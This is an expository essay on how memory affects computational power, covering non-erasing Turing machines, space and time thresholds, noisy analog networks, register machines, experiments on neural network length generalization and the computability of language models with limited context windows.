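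Copying takes time and tape. An ordinary machine that runs for t steps uses at most t squares. Copying these by going back and forth takes about t² steps, and simulating the whole run takes t copies, for a total of about t³ steps. A run of 1,000 steps may become one of around a billion, filling up to about three million squares. With Wang's own coding, the running time grew exponentially. Neary and colleagues proved that about t³ steps are enough, and that the same holds for a physical machine that the logician Gisbert Hasenjaeger built from relays in the 1960s. Its control unit has four states and carries out programs for Wang's machine. Two of its three tapes are read-only, and it can add marks to the third but not erase them.

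A machine that can write in fresh space and later read what it wrote can therefore match any Turing machine, even if it can never alter a record. The phrase "read-write memory" implies the ability to overwrite, which is more than the proofs require. Gallistel and King would need a further reason, such as saving space or time, to show that a brain must be able to overwrite its records.

But the supply of fresh space is essential. *One-Tape Turing Machine Variants and Language Recognition* (2015) discusses limited automata, which work only on the squares that hold the input and can rewrite each square only during the first d visits to it. When d is 1, these machines recognise only regular languages, even if they can guess. For any larger fixed d, the guessing versions recognise exactly the same languages as guessing automata with one stack.

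### How much memory, and how much time

A small amount of writable memory may be no better than none. In 1965, Richard Stearns, Juris Hartmanis and Philip Lewis found how much is needed to make a difference, using a Turing machine with a read-only input tape and a separate work tape. They measured memory by the number of squares used on the work tape. If this number has a fixed limit, the machine is equivalent to a finite automaton, because each combination of state, work-tape contents and head position on that tape can count as one state of a larger automaton.

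Suppose the machine reads its input once, from left to right, and checks that a row of a's is followed by an equal row of b's. It must be in a different condition after each number of a's. With two symbols, s squares can hold 2ˢ different contents, so the number of squares has to grow roughly as log n, where n is the input's length. That many squares are also enough, because the machine can count the a's in binary and then count back down. For a million a's, it needs about twenty squares. *Inkdots as advice for finite automata* (2015) notes that any deterministic one-way machine whose work space grows more slowly than log n recognises only regular languages.

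If the machine can reread its input, the threshold falls to log log n, the logarithm of the logarithm of the input's length. That much memory is enough to recognize lists of consecutive binary numbers, such as 1, 10, 11, 100, and so on. The machine checks that each number is one more than the last by going back and forth between matching digits, and it only has to keep track of which digit it has reached. A list that runs up to a million is nearly 20 million symbols long, but its numbers have at most 20 digits, so the machine can keep its place with a few counters of five binary digits each.

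The proof that less than log log n work space adds nothing reuses the table from the proof about re-reading, with the machine's conditions in place of its states. The number of conditions grows exponentially with the number s of work squares, and the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of conditions. If the input is long enough, two places in it have the same table. Cutting out the stretch between them does not change what the machine does on the rest, provided the cut avoids the place where the machine first uses its last work square. The shortest input that makes the machine use s squares therefore cannot be longer than a double exponential of s. This means that work space that grows without limit must keep reaching some fixed fraction of log log n, so a machine limited to space that grows more slowly than log log n uses only a constant number of squares. *On Store Languages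 of Language Acceptors* (2017) gives both thresholds, including for machines that guess, as long as the limit on space applies to every run.

The threshold depends on the exact rules. If a guessing machine reads its input once and only the accepting run that uses the least memory counts, the threshold is log log n instead of log n. Bednárová, Geffert and colleagues (2014) show in *New Results on the Minimum Amount of Useful Space* that a stack of height log log n can also be useful to an automaton that can move back over its input.

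Time imposes a limit as well. In 1965, Frederick Hennie proved that a deterministic machine with one freely rewritable tape, which also holds the input, recognises only a regular language if its number of steps is at most proportional to the length of the input. Pighizzini (2009), in *Nondeterministic One-Tape Off-Line Turing Machines and Their Time Complexity*, observes that the ability to store data on the tape is useless under this restriction.

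Hennie's proof considers each boundary between two squares and lists the states in which the head crosses it. The two sides of the tape influence each other only through this list. If a machine accepts a string and two boundaries have the same list, it also accepts the string left after cutting out the stretch between them. So if a machine accepts only a's followed by equally many b's, then on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's, the 1,000 boundaries that follow an a must all have different lists. Otherwise, the machine would also accept a string with too few a's. A machine with four states has only 340 possible lists with one to four entries, so it must cross at least 660 of these boundaries five times or more. For longer strings, the typical number of crossings must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the length, so the total number of steps grows at least as fast as n log n.

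Boris Trakhtenbrot and Hartmanis independently proved the n log n bound for every language that is not regular. *Theory of One Tape Linear Time Turing Machines* notes that some machines reach this bound. To test whether a row of a's is followed by an equal number of b's, a machine can sweep along the tape, check that the numbers of unmarked a's and unmarked b's are both odd or both even, and mark off every other unmarked letter in each row. Each sweep halves the number of unmarked letters and compares one binary digit of the two numbers. For 1,000 of each letter, ten sweeps and a final check take a little over 20,000 steps, whereas the machine that marks off one pair at a time takes 2,002,001.

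Hennie's theorem depends on the machine having only one tape. With a second tape, the machine can copy the a's onto it and then run back over the copy as it reads the b's, which takes a linear number of steps. The theorem also fails for guessing machines if their running time is that of the fastest accepting run. Pighizzini proved that the n log n bound still holds for them if their running time is that of the slowest accepting run.

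### Pebbles in a maze

So far, the extra memory has been part of the machine, but in research on mazes it lies in the machine's surroundings. The mazes are flat grids in which walls block some squares. A finite automaton stands on one square, senses which neighbouring squares are blocked, and can tell north, south, east and west apart. It must visit every square it can reach.

Lothar Budach proved in the 1970s that no finite automaton can explore every finite maze. Each automaton fails on some maze that a different automaton might be able to explore. As in multiplication, part of the difficulty is that an automaton soon starts to cycle when its input is constant, as it is on a large stretch of open floor.

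Michael Rabin suggested letting the automaton drop pebbles and pick them up again. In 1978, Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen proved that two pebbles are enough to search every finite maze of this kind, and a later proof showed that one is not enough. With a pebble on the floor, the automaton can follow a wall around and detect that it has returned to its starting point. Two pebbles can also store a number as the distance between them, much as Minsky's machine does with the distance between its head and a mark. *Algorithms for maze searching* points out that one fixed plan works in every maze, and that the automaton still has no map when it finishes.

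A pebble records only its own location. In a related model, Beame et al. treat pebbles as standing for the names of places that an algorithm would otherwise record in its workspace. Naming one square takes about 20 binary digits in a maze of a million squares, and more in a larger maze. The amount that each pebble records therefore grows with the maze, while the number of pebbles and the number of states stay the same. The automaton overcomes its limit without any growth in its own memory, as Turing's calculating person does by using paper. Some organisms likewise leave trails that they later sense.

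Blum and William Sakoda proved that no fixed team of finite automata can search every three-dimensional maze. No fixed number of pebbles is enough either, since an automaton can do anything a pebble can.

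## Counting arguments for systems of finite size

The proofs in the last two sections concern tasks with no limit on input size, such as checking brackets nested to any depth or multiplying numbers of any length. No real system has to do this. A brain has finitely many cells, and a computer has finitely many memory chips. If each therefore has only finitely many possible states, each is a finite automaton, and the proofs give no reason to think that a brain needs anything more. Akhlaghpour cites a 1993 article by van der Velde for the claim that the finite automaton is the right model for physical systems in general.

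### Finite storage and noise

*On the relevance of the neurobiological analogue of the finite-state architecture* (Petersson, 2005) gives two arguments for treating the brain as a finite automaton.

One such argument starts from limits on storage. A finite automaton can carry out the step-by-step rules of any classical machine, including a Turing machine. The machines differ in the memory the rules work on, mainly in whether it is limited. A Turing machine with a tape of fixed length, for example, is equivalent to a finite automaton with many more states. A brain presumably has limited short-term and long-term storage, so some finite automaton can match everything it does. Petersson adds that human behaviour is consistent with this, because people can handle nested structures only up to a limited depth.

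The other argument covers systems whose parts vary continuously, as the voltage of a nerve cell does. A brain's quantities stay within bounds and are subject to several internal sources of noise, so they have only finitely many distinguishable values, even though a continuous quantity can in principle take infinitely many. If a voltage ranges over 100 millivolts and noise hides any difference smaller than 1 millivolt, the voltage has about 100 distinguishable values. Ten such cells together have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, distinguishable states.

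In *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, Maass and Orponen proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces the computational power of the systems they modeled to that of a finite automaton. Their model covers networks of continuously varying cells and networks of cells that communicate by electrical spikes.

### Storing a tape in the digits of one quantity

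Without noise, a network of fixed size can do much more. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) describes a network of fewer than 100,000 idealised cells that simulates a universal Turing machine. *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* (Siegelmann, 1992) reduces the number to about 1,000. These networks store the machine's tape in the digits of a few cells' activity, so they never need to grow.

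Akhlaghpour explains the method with decimal digits, although the published constructions use other number systems. The number 0.314 can serve as a stack with 3 on top. To put a 2 on the stack, the system adds 2 and divides by 10, which gives 0.2314. To remove the 2, the system multiplies by 10 to get 2.314, then reads off the whole number 2 and subtracts it. A single quantity can hold any number of digits this way, and two stacks are enough to simulate a tape.

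The power of such a network depends on its weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each cell influences the others. Each cell adds up the weighted activity of the others, then sets any sum below 0 to 0 and any sum above 1 to 1. If all the weights are whole numbers and every cell starts at 0 or 1, every sum is a whole number, so every cell stays at 0 or 1. The network is then a finite automaton, like those of McCulloch and Pitts. With fractions as weights, it has the power of a Turing machine. Petersson notes that arbitrary real numbers give it even more. A real number has infinitely many digits, which need not follow any rule. If its builder could somehow put the answers to infinitely many questions that no Turing machine can answer into a single weight, the network would only have to read them out.

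Noise removes these advantages because each further digit has a tenth of the effect of the one before. If noise disturbs a cell's activity by about 0.001, only about three decimal digits survive, or roughly ten bits. Akhlaghpour estimates that even a perfect engineer would reach the limit set by Planck's constant after about a hundred bits, though this figure is rough because the constant's numerical value depends on the units. A strand of RNA, by contrast, can go on growing, and adding five units, each of one of four kinds, provides about as much extra memory as three more decimal places of precision.

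Errors in the rules cause a separate problem, even if the activity is free of noise. In Akhlaghpour's example, the system divides by 9.99 instead of 10 each time it adds an item, and multiplies by 10.01 each time it removes one. After ten rounds of adding and removing a 0, the stack should be unchanged, but 0.314159 has become about 0.3205, so only the first digit is still right.

### Moore's conjecture

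A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently small change to its governing equations preserves its overall pattern of behaviour, including the number of resting points and cycles. The digit-stacking systems are not structurally stable. The physicist Cristopher Moore, who devised some of the first, reviewed them in *Finite-Dimensional Analog Computers* (1998). As Akhlaghpour reports it, Moore conjectured that no system with a fixed number of continuous quantities can perform universal computation if it is structurally stable or "generic", meaning typical in any reasonable sense. Akhlaghpour described the conjecture as still unrefuted in 2020, and concluded that networks of fixed size are weaker than Turing machines for all practical purposes.

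Cotler and Rezchikov (2024), in *Computational Dynamical Systems*, proved much of the part about stability. They considered smooth, reversible systems that change in discrete steps, and required each configuration of the Turing machine to correspond to a whole region of the system's possible conditions, so that the simulation tolerates slight errors in the initial conditions. They showed that no structurally stable system of this kind can simulate a universal Turing machine under that requirement.

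Their proof is a counting argument. A universal machine can imitate, for every n, a machine that does nothing except keep whichever of n possible contents it starts with. To imitate that machine, a continuous system needs n separate regions that it never leaves once it has entered them. But a structurally stable system of this kind has a fixed number of patterns into which it can settle, and each region must contain at least one of them entirely. A system with twelve such patterns can therefore have at most twelve regions, so it cannot imitate the machine when n is thirteen.

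Systems that are not structurally stable can escape the theorem. Cotler and Rezchikov describe a smooth system on a disc that simulates a universal machine and tolerates some error in its starting condition. But the tolerated error has to shrink towards zero for some configurations, because infinitely many regions must fit on one disc. They note that noise of a fixed size would make a system practically indistinguishable from one with finitely many states.

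The part of Moore's conjecture about typical systems is harder, and Cotler and Rezchikov proved a version of it only under strong extra assumptions. Rojas and Yampolsky (2026), in *The computational capacity of the Logistic family*, settled it for one much-studied family. A system in this family repeatedly replaces a number x by ax(1 − x), where a is a fixed setting between 0 and 4. Starting from 0.5, they record a 1 whenever the new value is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. With a = 3.8, the values are about 0.95, 0.18, 0.56, 0.94, 0.23 and 0.67, so the record begins 101101. They assign each question put to the system a short pattern of 0s and 1s and check whether that pattern ever occurs in the record.

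For some exceptional settings, obtaining these answers is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary Turing machine will halt, which makes the system universal in their sense. For almost every setting, an ordinary algorithm that can look up the digits of a gives the same answers quickly. A setting chosen at random has probability zero of being exceptional.

Another way around the noise is to let the quantities grow. Graça and Zhong (2021), in *Analytic one-dimensional maps and two-dimensional ordinary differential equations*, store the tape as whole numbers instead of decimal places. The system can then correct small errors by pushing each value back towards the nearest whole number. One of their functions replaces x with x − 0.2 sin(2πx), which turns 3.1 into about 2.98. The same error tolerance works for tapes of every length, but the numbers have no upper limit. With ten symbols, a tape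 of thirty squares may need a number close to 10³⁰, and no voltage or chemical concentration in a cell covers such a range.

(Moore also conjectured that no analytic function, a particularly smooth kind, can simulate a universal machine within a bounded space. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) disproved this, but the disproof does not address structural stability.)

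Bounded systems with a fixed number of parts and a fixed level of noise are therefore finite automata, so the objection is correct on this point. The proofs about unlimited inputs do not establish that a brain needs a tape. Any argument that it does must depend on how large an automaton a given task would require.

### From tables to states to registers

Adding two ten-digit numbers is a finite task, so a look-up table can do it. The table needs 10¹⁰ × 10¹⁰ = 10²⁰ entries, one for every pair of numbers. A machine that wrote a billion entries a second would take more than 3,000 years to fill it. The procedure children learn at school needs a table of only 200 entries, one for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, and consults it ten times.

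The computer scientist Hector Levesque used a harder case, the addition of ten ten-digit numbers. The table for this needs 10¹⁰⁰ entries, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The school procedure still needs only its 200 entries if it keeps a running total. Adding the other nine numbers to the first, in at most 11 columns each time, takes no more than 99 look-ups.

Gallistel and King move from look-up tables to states to registers, which are places that hold an item until something replaces it. Addition shows what each step saves. The 200-entry table is the rule table of the two-state adding machine described earlier, so a state that records the carry is enough to cut the table from 10²⁰ entries to 200, provided that the digits arrive in pairs or remain visible on a page.

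If one ten-digit number arrives in full before the other, an automaton needs at least 10¹⁰ states to add them, and a list of its rules has at least as many rows. A machine with a ten-place register can instead store the first number and use the 200-entry table to add the second to it digit by digit.

The same comparison applies to memory for durations, another of Gallistel and King's topics. Suppose an animal has to remember ten durations, each of which can take any of 100 values. There are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible combinations, so an automaton needs that many states. Seven bits can distinguish 128 values, so ten seven-bit registers, 70 bits in all, are enough. When the fourth duration changes, the register machine resets seven bits and leaves the other 63 unchanged. In a table of the automaton's rules, the instruction "the fourth duration is now 37" takes up 10²⁰ rows, one for each state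 the automaton might be in.

But the register machine's 70 bits also give it states, because 70 two-way switches have 2⁷⁰ possible settings, more than 10²¹, and each setting is a state. An automaton with 2⁷⁰ states can compute anything the register machine computes. Conversely, 70 switches can label the states of any automaton with up to 2⁷⁰ states. A store and a set of states can compute the same things, though they are organised differently. Having 10²⁰ states seems impossible for a brain only if each state needs its own part.

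### Why organisation matters

Labelling the states takes few bits, but the system must also compute the next label from the present one and the input. In 1949, the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that most functions of n bits need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with n, so computing the next label usually takes a very large circuit.

There are far more functions than small circuits. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits assigns an answer to each of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, inputs, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 such functions. In a circuit of 30,000 two-input gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds, and each of its inputs comes from one of the 20 input wires or from another gate. That gives fewer than 2³⁴ ways to specify each gate, and so fewer than 2 to the power 1,020,000 such circuits. Circuits of this size can therefore compute only a tiny fraction of the functions. By the same calculation,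 most yes-or-no functions of 70 bits need more than 8 × 10¹⁸ gates.

Addition is one of the rare exceptions. Two 35-bit numbers also total 70 bits, but a standard circuit adds them with at most 175 gates, five per column, because every column follows the same rule. A modest-sized system can therefore have an enormous number of states only if its rules have this kind of regularity.

*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) applies this reasoning to a giant table that could hold a conversation, and asks whether it would think. The table has to cover an hour of typed messages between a judge and the machine. Even with limits on length and vocabulary, McDermott estimates more than 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn, and more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ positions in the conversation over about fifty exchanges. Numbering these positions takes only a few kilobytes,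 but the circuitry that gets from one to the next would be astronomically large if the transitions had no pattern.

McDermott also shows how much a single register can shrink the table. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks what the name was. A table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every name the judge might have given. With 10,000 possible names, that makes 10,000 copies. If the judge also mentions one of 10,000 home towns, it makes 100 million. One register for the name and one for the town reduce these to a single copy with two gaps to fill in. But McDermott doubts that registers and similar devices would make much difference to the full table, because the judge can vary far more than names and towns.

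These calculations rule out giant tables and unstructured lists of states, but a system could follow regular rules without the addressable registers that Gallistel and King have in mind. Ten adjustable connections between nerve cells, each with 100 distinguishable strengths, would also have 10²⁰ combinations, and one could change while the others stayed the same. The number of states alone therefore does not show whether a system uses registers or adjustable connections.

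An addressable memory reduces the hardware needed to compare stored items. Suppose the animal has to say which of any two remembered durations is longer. If each stored duration has fixed wiring and no signal can select it, the animal needs a separate comparing device for every pair. Ten durations make 45 pairs, which is feasible, but 1,000 durations make 499,500. With an addressable memory, one comparing device is enough for any number of durations, although the wiring that selects them grows with their number. The saving increases with the number of durations, but far more slowly than the exponential growth in hardware that rules out the tables. Whether a brain would need this saving depends on how many items it stores and in how many ways it combines them.

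### The size of a description and the memory in use

Akhlaghpour replies to the finiteness objection that physical limits apply to every machine in the theory. A finite automaton can read an input of any length, which takes unlimited time and energy. If its definition limited these, it could handle inputs only up to some fixed length, and a look-up table could replace it. So the reasoning that reduces every Turing machine to a finite automaton also reduces every finite automaton to a look-up table. Akhlaghpour would leave such limits out of all the definitions and ask instead what limits a machine's memory. A finite automaton's memory is limited by the description of its rules, while a Turing machine's is limited only by the supply of tape.

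Casares (2012), in *Proof of Church's Thesis*, applies the same distinction to machines that someone could build. Casares divides a Turing machine into its tape and its processor, which is everything else. A "finite Turing machine" has an ordinary processor and a tape of limited length. Two such machines are equivalent if they have the same processor, even if one has far more tape.

Wells's bracket checkers illustrate the difference. With a tape just long enough for 50 opening and 50 closing brackets, the three-state Turing machine can check them, and so can the automaton with 51 states. To reach a depth of 500, an engineer can lengthen the Turing machine's tape without changing its three states, whereas the automaton needs 450 new states and rules for each of them. Both devices are still finite after these changes.

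The distinction therefore applies to finite systems, but it requires a boundary between the rules and the store. A laptop passes the test if its description covers only the processor, since the same processor can work with more memory. It fails if the description includes every memory chip. There is no agreed boundary for a brain. Akhlaghpour includes all of a network's cells, connections and connection strengths in its description, which makes any network of fixed size a finite automaton by definition. Someone who thinks changeable connections are the brain's store would exclude them from the description.

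The two bracket checkers differ in the physical device that carries out the rules, which has to grow for one checker but not for the other. The length of a written description cannot settle where the boundary lies. The 501-state automaton has over a thousand rules, but one sentence covers nearly all of them: an opening bracket raises the state number by one, and a closing bracket lowers it by one. The sentence for 5,001 states is hardly longer.

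With this boundary in place, the distinction supports a weaker claim than the original. A system whose states are all built into its rules cannot take on larger tasks just by being given more space. A finite system without a separate store can still compute any particular finite function if it has enough states.

People with pencil and paper can clearly use an extendable external memory. Casares assumes that a person's calculating ability is that of a universal machine with a finite tape, and argues that otherwise people could carry out only one algorithm, whereas they can follow the steps of any program. But a person following a long program usually writes things down, and the paper is then the extendable memory. Human calculation is therefore good evidence for a processor that can use an external memory, but much weaker evidence for an extendable memory inside the head.

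Counting does establish a minimum for any finite system. To keep 10²⁰ different pasts apart, a system needs at least 67 two-way switches, or their equivalent, that earlier inputs can set and that affect later behaviour. The switches can be registers, connections or circulating signals. They are memory in the broad sense that Granger uses. Evidence for the narrower kind has to come from how a system performs on inputs larger than those it was built or trained for. If its rules are separate from its store, the same rules should work on longer inputs until the store is full. If each case depends on its own state or connection, success at one size gives little reason to expect success at larger sizes. Researchers can check, for example, whether a network that has learned to match brackets nested five deep can also match them ten deep.

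## Experiments with artificial neural networks

Training an artificial neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to bring its answers on a set of examples closer to the correct ones. Researchers can train two networks on the same task, one with a writable store and one without, and then test both on inputs much longer than the training examples.

### Networks with a stack or a tape

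Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the weakest machine that can do them. From weakest to strongest, the machines are finite automata, automata with one stack, machines with a tape as long as the input, and Turing machines. They trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

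The basic network was recurrent, meaning it carries a state from each symbol to the next. Some recurrent networks also had a stack, and others had a tape. Two standard designs without a separate store were trained for comparison. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose units can hold a value over many steps, which allows it to count. A transformer, the design behind current language models, receives all the symbols at once.

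The table gives the percentage of correct output symbols, averaged over the test lengths, for the best of at least ten training runs. Guessing scores 20% on sorting and 50% on the other tasks.

| Task | Recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 52.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Write a string twice | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
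| Add two binary numbers | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Multiply two binary numbers | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Sort symbols of five kinds | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Most of these results agree with the proofs. Parity needs only two states, so the plain recurrent network can compute it. A stack returns the last symbol first, the order that reversal requires. In the addition task, one number arrives in full before the other, so no fixed number of states is enough for every length. A stack does not help, because the numbers arrive lowest digit first and the stack would return the first number's highest digit first. The tape network can add but not multiply, because it takes only one step per symbol and the number of steps in long multiplication grows with the square of the length.

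The researchers also looked at how the networks used their stores. On the reversal task, the stack network pushed each symbol onto the stack as it arrived and then popped them all. On the parity task, it never pushed anything.

The transformer fails on parity even though it can access the whole string, so a shortage of memory does not explain the failure. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the way the transformer encodes each symbol's position. Positions beyond 40 never occurred in training, and activity in the network's first layer looked completely different at length 150 than at length 40. Ruoss and colleagues later compared eleven ways of encoding position, some of which used positions up to 2,048 in training. Their best transformer scored 95.1% on reversal but only 52.6% on parity. A network can therefore fail on long inputs for reasons unrelated to its memory.

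### A controller that reads only matches

He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, trace such failures to what a network reads when it chooses its next action. One way to reverse a string, for example, is to store each symbol under its position and look up the positions in reverse order. If a network is trained only on strings of up to 40 symbols, its training does not determine what it will do at position 41.

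The other way uses a counter that the network changes but never reads. The network raises the counter by one for each incoming symbol and stores the symbol under the new value. To produce output, it retrieves the symbol most recently stored under the counter's current value, outputs it, and lowers the counter by one. For the string abc, it stores a, b and c under 1, 2 and 3, then retrieves c at 3, b at 2 and a at 1. The part of the network that chooses how to change the counter receives only the present symbol and the retrieved symbol. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are eight possible situations, because the network is either receiving input or producing output, and the present and retrieved symbols each have two possible values. Strings of length two already produce all eight.

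He and Wu built a network on this principle. Its controller, the part they trained, has 256 units. The controller moves three counters, which they call clocks, and at every step it adds a record to a growing list, filed under the clocks' current readings. It can move a clock by one or two readings in either direction or reset it to zero. It then receives the latest record that matches a clock's reading, if there is one. The machine never erases a record, but a newer one with the same reading takes precedence, much as Wang's machine ignores its old copies of the tape.

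Each clock combines five rings that repeat after 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 moves. Because these numbers share no factor, the combination repeats only after 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 moves. He and Wu prove that such a machine can simulate any Turing machine if its clocks never repeat and it has enough steps without input.

They trained three copies of the network on each of Delétang and colleagues' 15 tasks, again on strings of up to 40 symbols. Of these 45 runs, 30 reached 99% accuracy on strings of 31 to 40 symbols, and 27 of the 30 also averaged at least 99% on strings of 41 to 500. With the same training data, 19 LSTM runs reached 99% on the short strings and 12 of them also did so on the long ones, all on tasks that a finite automaton can do. Nineteen transformer runs also reached 99% on the short strings, but none did on the long ones.

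He and Wu's network solved nine tasks. No LSTM or transformer solved five of these:

- reversing a string
- writing a string twice
- listing the contents of a stack after a series of pushes and pops
- moving every second symbol to the front
- adding binary numbers

Because the controller never receives the clocks' readings, He and Wu could give a trained network larger rings without training it again. They trained three copies to reverse strings of at most five symbols, then replaced the rings with ones of 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23, whose combined position repeats only after 1,062,347 moves. All three copies correctly reversed a string of a million symbols. The controller works like the processor of Casares's finite Turing machine, which stays the same when an engineer lengthens the tape.

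The theory also predicts how the network fails when a string is too long for its clocks. The readings repeat, so the controller retrieves a symbol from the wrong position, which still matches the correct one half the time if the string is random 0s and 1s. With rings of 3, 4 and 5, the readings repeat after 60 moves. On a random string of 120 symbols, the first 60 answers and half of the rest should be right, for a score of 75%. Across 81 combinations of network, rings and string length, the measured scores differed from the predictions by 0.27 percentage points on average.

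Exact matching was essential for long strings. When He and Wu let each look-up return a blend of records with nearby readings, every run still mastered the short strings, but at 500 symbols the runs scored only 48% to 71% on the four retrained tasks that depend on stored records.

### Having a memory and learning to use it

He and Wu's network failed to solve six of the 15 tasks. On one of them, following moves around a cycle of five places, two of the three runs succeeded. No known procedure for multiplication or square roots keeps pace with the input in this format. A multiplication program that He and Wu wrote by hand was exact up to length 100 when the machine had about n²/2 extra steps, but scored at most 52.0% without them. Sorting five kinds of symbol seems to need four separate counts, and the network had only three clocks. With a fourth clock, training produced a machine that sorted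 every test string correctly.

The remaining failures, on equations and bracketed arithmetic, are harder to attribute to the design of the memory. One clock moving up and down can serve as a stack, which is enough for arithmetic with brackets. Delétang and colleagues' stack network scored 96.1% on that task, while He and Wu's network averaged 27.0%. On short expressions, two of its three copies answered about 90% correctly, and they still answered 83% and 84% correctly when He and Wu removed all their records. These controllers had learned to keep short expressions mostly in their own states and made little use of the memory.

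A network can also use its memory and still learn the wrong rule. After training on binary sums of up to ten symbols, He and Wu's networks relied on their records to add correctly at those lengths. But they failed on all 256 sums of two random 100-digit binary numbers. After training on sums of up to twenty symbols, they got at least 99.2% of the 100-digit sums exactly right.

Networks can also fail to learn tasks that they could in principle compute without a separate store. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) trained recurrent networks to track the order of a few objects through a series of rearrangements. Four objects have 24 possible orders, so an automaton with 24 states can do this. An LSTM scored 100% after training on 50,000 examples and 36.8% after training on 3,000. Rescaling some of the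 weights in their own networks greatly improved the results of training without changing what the networks could in principle compute.

Success in these experiments therefore shows that a certain kind of memory, together with a certain kind of training, is sufficient for a task at the lengths tested. Failure is weaker evidence because, as Delétang and colleagues point out, some setting of the weights might have solved a task that their training never solved. The arithmetic in the last section supports this. A network needs at least 2⁵⁰⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵⁰, to reverse every binary string of 500 symbols. If each of an LSTM's 256 units had only 100 distinguishable values, the network would have 10⁵¹² states. The LSTM therefore has enough states, but training did not find an organised way to use them. The contrast with the stack and tape networks suggests that a separate store makes one much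 easier to find.

Applying these results to brains takes a further step. A standard training run in He and Wu's experiments used 384,000 strings and adjusted the whole controller after every 32 of them, and nobody has shown that animals learn this way. The tests also go far beyond what people can do unaided. Few people could listen to 500 random digits once and repeat them backwards, so failure at that length does not distinguish a network from a person without paper. He and Wu identify their clocks and records with parts of the hippocampal system. They also ran their trained controllers on simulated nerve cells, and the output was identical on all 1,920 test inputs. This shows that a network of such cells could carry out the procedure, but not that any brain does.

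### Language models and their context windows

The transformers in these tests had to answer without writing anything down. A language model uses its transformer to calculate which token, a word or piece of a word, should come next in a sequence, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats the process. The transformer can take in only a fixed number of tokens at a time, called its context window, and calculates with a fixed number of digits, called its precision.

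If a language model stores only the tokens in its context window and always picks the most likely next token, then the contents of the window are its state and determine what it does next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of possible states is finite, about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite automaton.

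Within the window, the model's own text can serve as working memory. Researchers call the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example 2 + 2 × (5 − 1) + 3. The model writes 2 + 2 × 4 + 3, then 2 + 8 + 3, then 10 + 3, and finally 13. Each line copies the expression with one change, and the model can ignore the earlier lines. This is again Wang's method of computing without erasing, and it uses up space in the same way.

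A more compact method is to write only the changes. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Brösamle and Eckstein construct transformers that simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. The head's past moves determine its position, so this log is enough to reconstruct the tape.

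### What happens when the window is full

A long task eventually produces more text than the transformer's context window can hold, so some rule must select what the transformer receives next. Cui, Wei and He (2026) prove in *Position* that this rule largely determines what the whole system can compute, even if the transformer stays the same.

Systems commonly replace older text with a summary, as several coding assistants do. If the summary has a fixed maximum length, the summary and the window together have only a fixed number of possible contents. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system can recognise only regular languages if it reads its input once. It cannot check whether one string of arbitrary length repeats another, or whether three binary numbers of arbitrary length form a correct sum.

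Another method treats the text as a queue. At each step, the transformer reads the first few tokens, and the system deletes the first one and adds the transformer's output to the back. If the text is a b c d and the window holds two tokens, the transformer reads a b and produces, say, x, which leaves b c d x. As with the queues discussed earlier, repeating this lets the system rewrite the whole text. The text never grows, because each step removes one token and adds one. Cui and colleagues prove that such a system has exactly the power of a Turing machine whose tape is limited in proportion to the input, and that a window of two tokens is enough. Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that a similar system can do anything a Turing machine can if each step may add up to two tokens, because the queue can then grow.

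Viriyasuthee considers agents, programs that run a language model in a loop and let it act on the results. Many agents divide a task into subtasks, finish each one, and return to the parent task. If an agent can attach only a limited number of notes to each task and cannot change earlier notes, it is equivalent to an automaton with a single stack. The unfinished tasks form the stack, and the agent can work only on the one it started most recently.

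Letting such an agent look up its own old notes can make it as powerful as a Turing machine, but only if there is no limit on the number of different labels for the notes. Viriyasuthee argues that with a fixed list of labels, the agent is fundamentally no more powerful than one with a stack. Ordinary retrieval systems, which search documents with a query of limited length, have this limitation. An addressable memory therefore needs addresses that can grow with it. In *Neural Paging* (2026), Chen and Liu prove that a language model with an outside memory can simulate any Turing machine if the memory grows with the input. They store the tape in blocks of fixed size, each labelled with its address.

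Such proofs may provide little information about the transformer. Cui and colleagues note that if the surrounding program can run arbitrary code, the system has the power of a Turing machine no matter which transformer it contains. They therefore allow the program only simple operations, such as moving a few tokens at a time.

### Whether the window belongs to the machine

Several papers nevertheless describe transformers themselves as Turing-complete, meaning that for every function a Turing machine can compute, some transformer computes it. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that write out intermediate steps and use standard attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. The proof covers all formal languages only if the transformer also encodes the distances between tokens.

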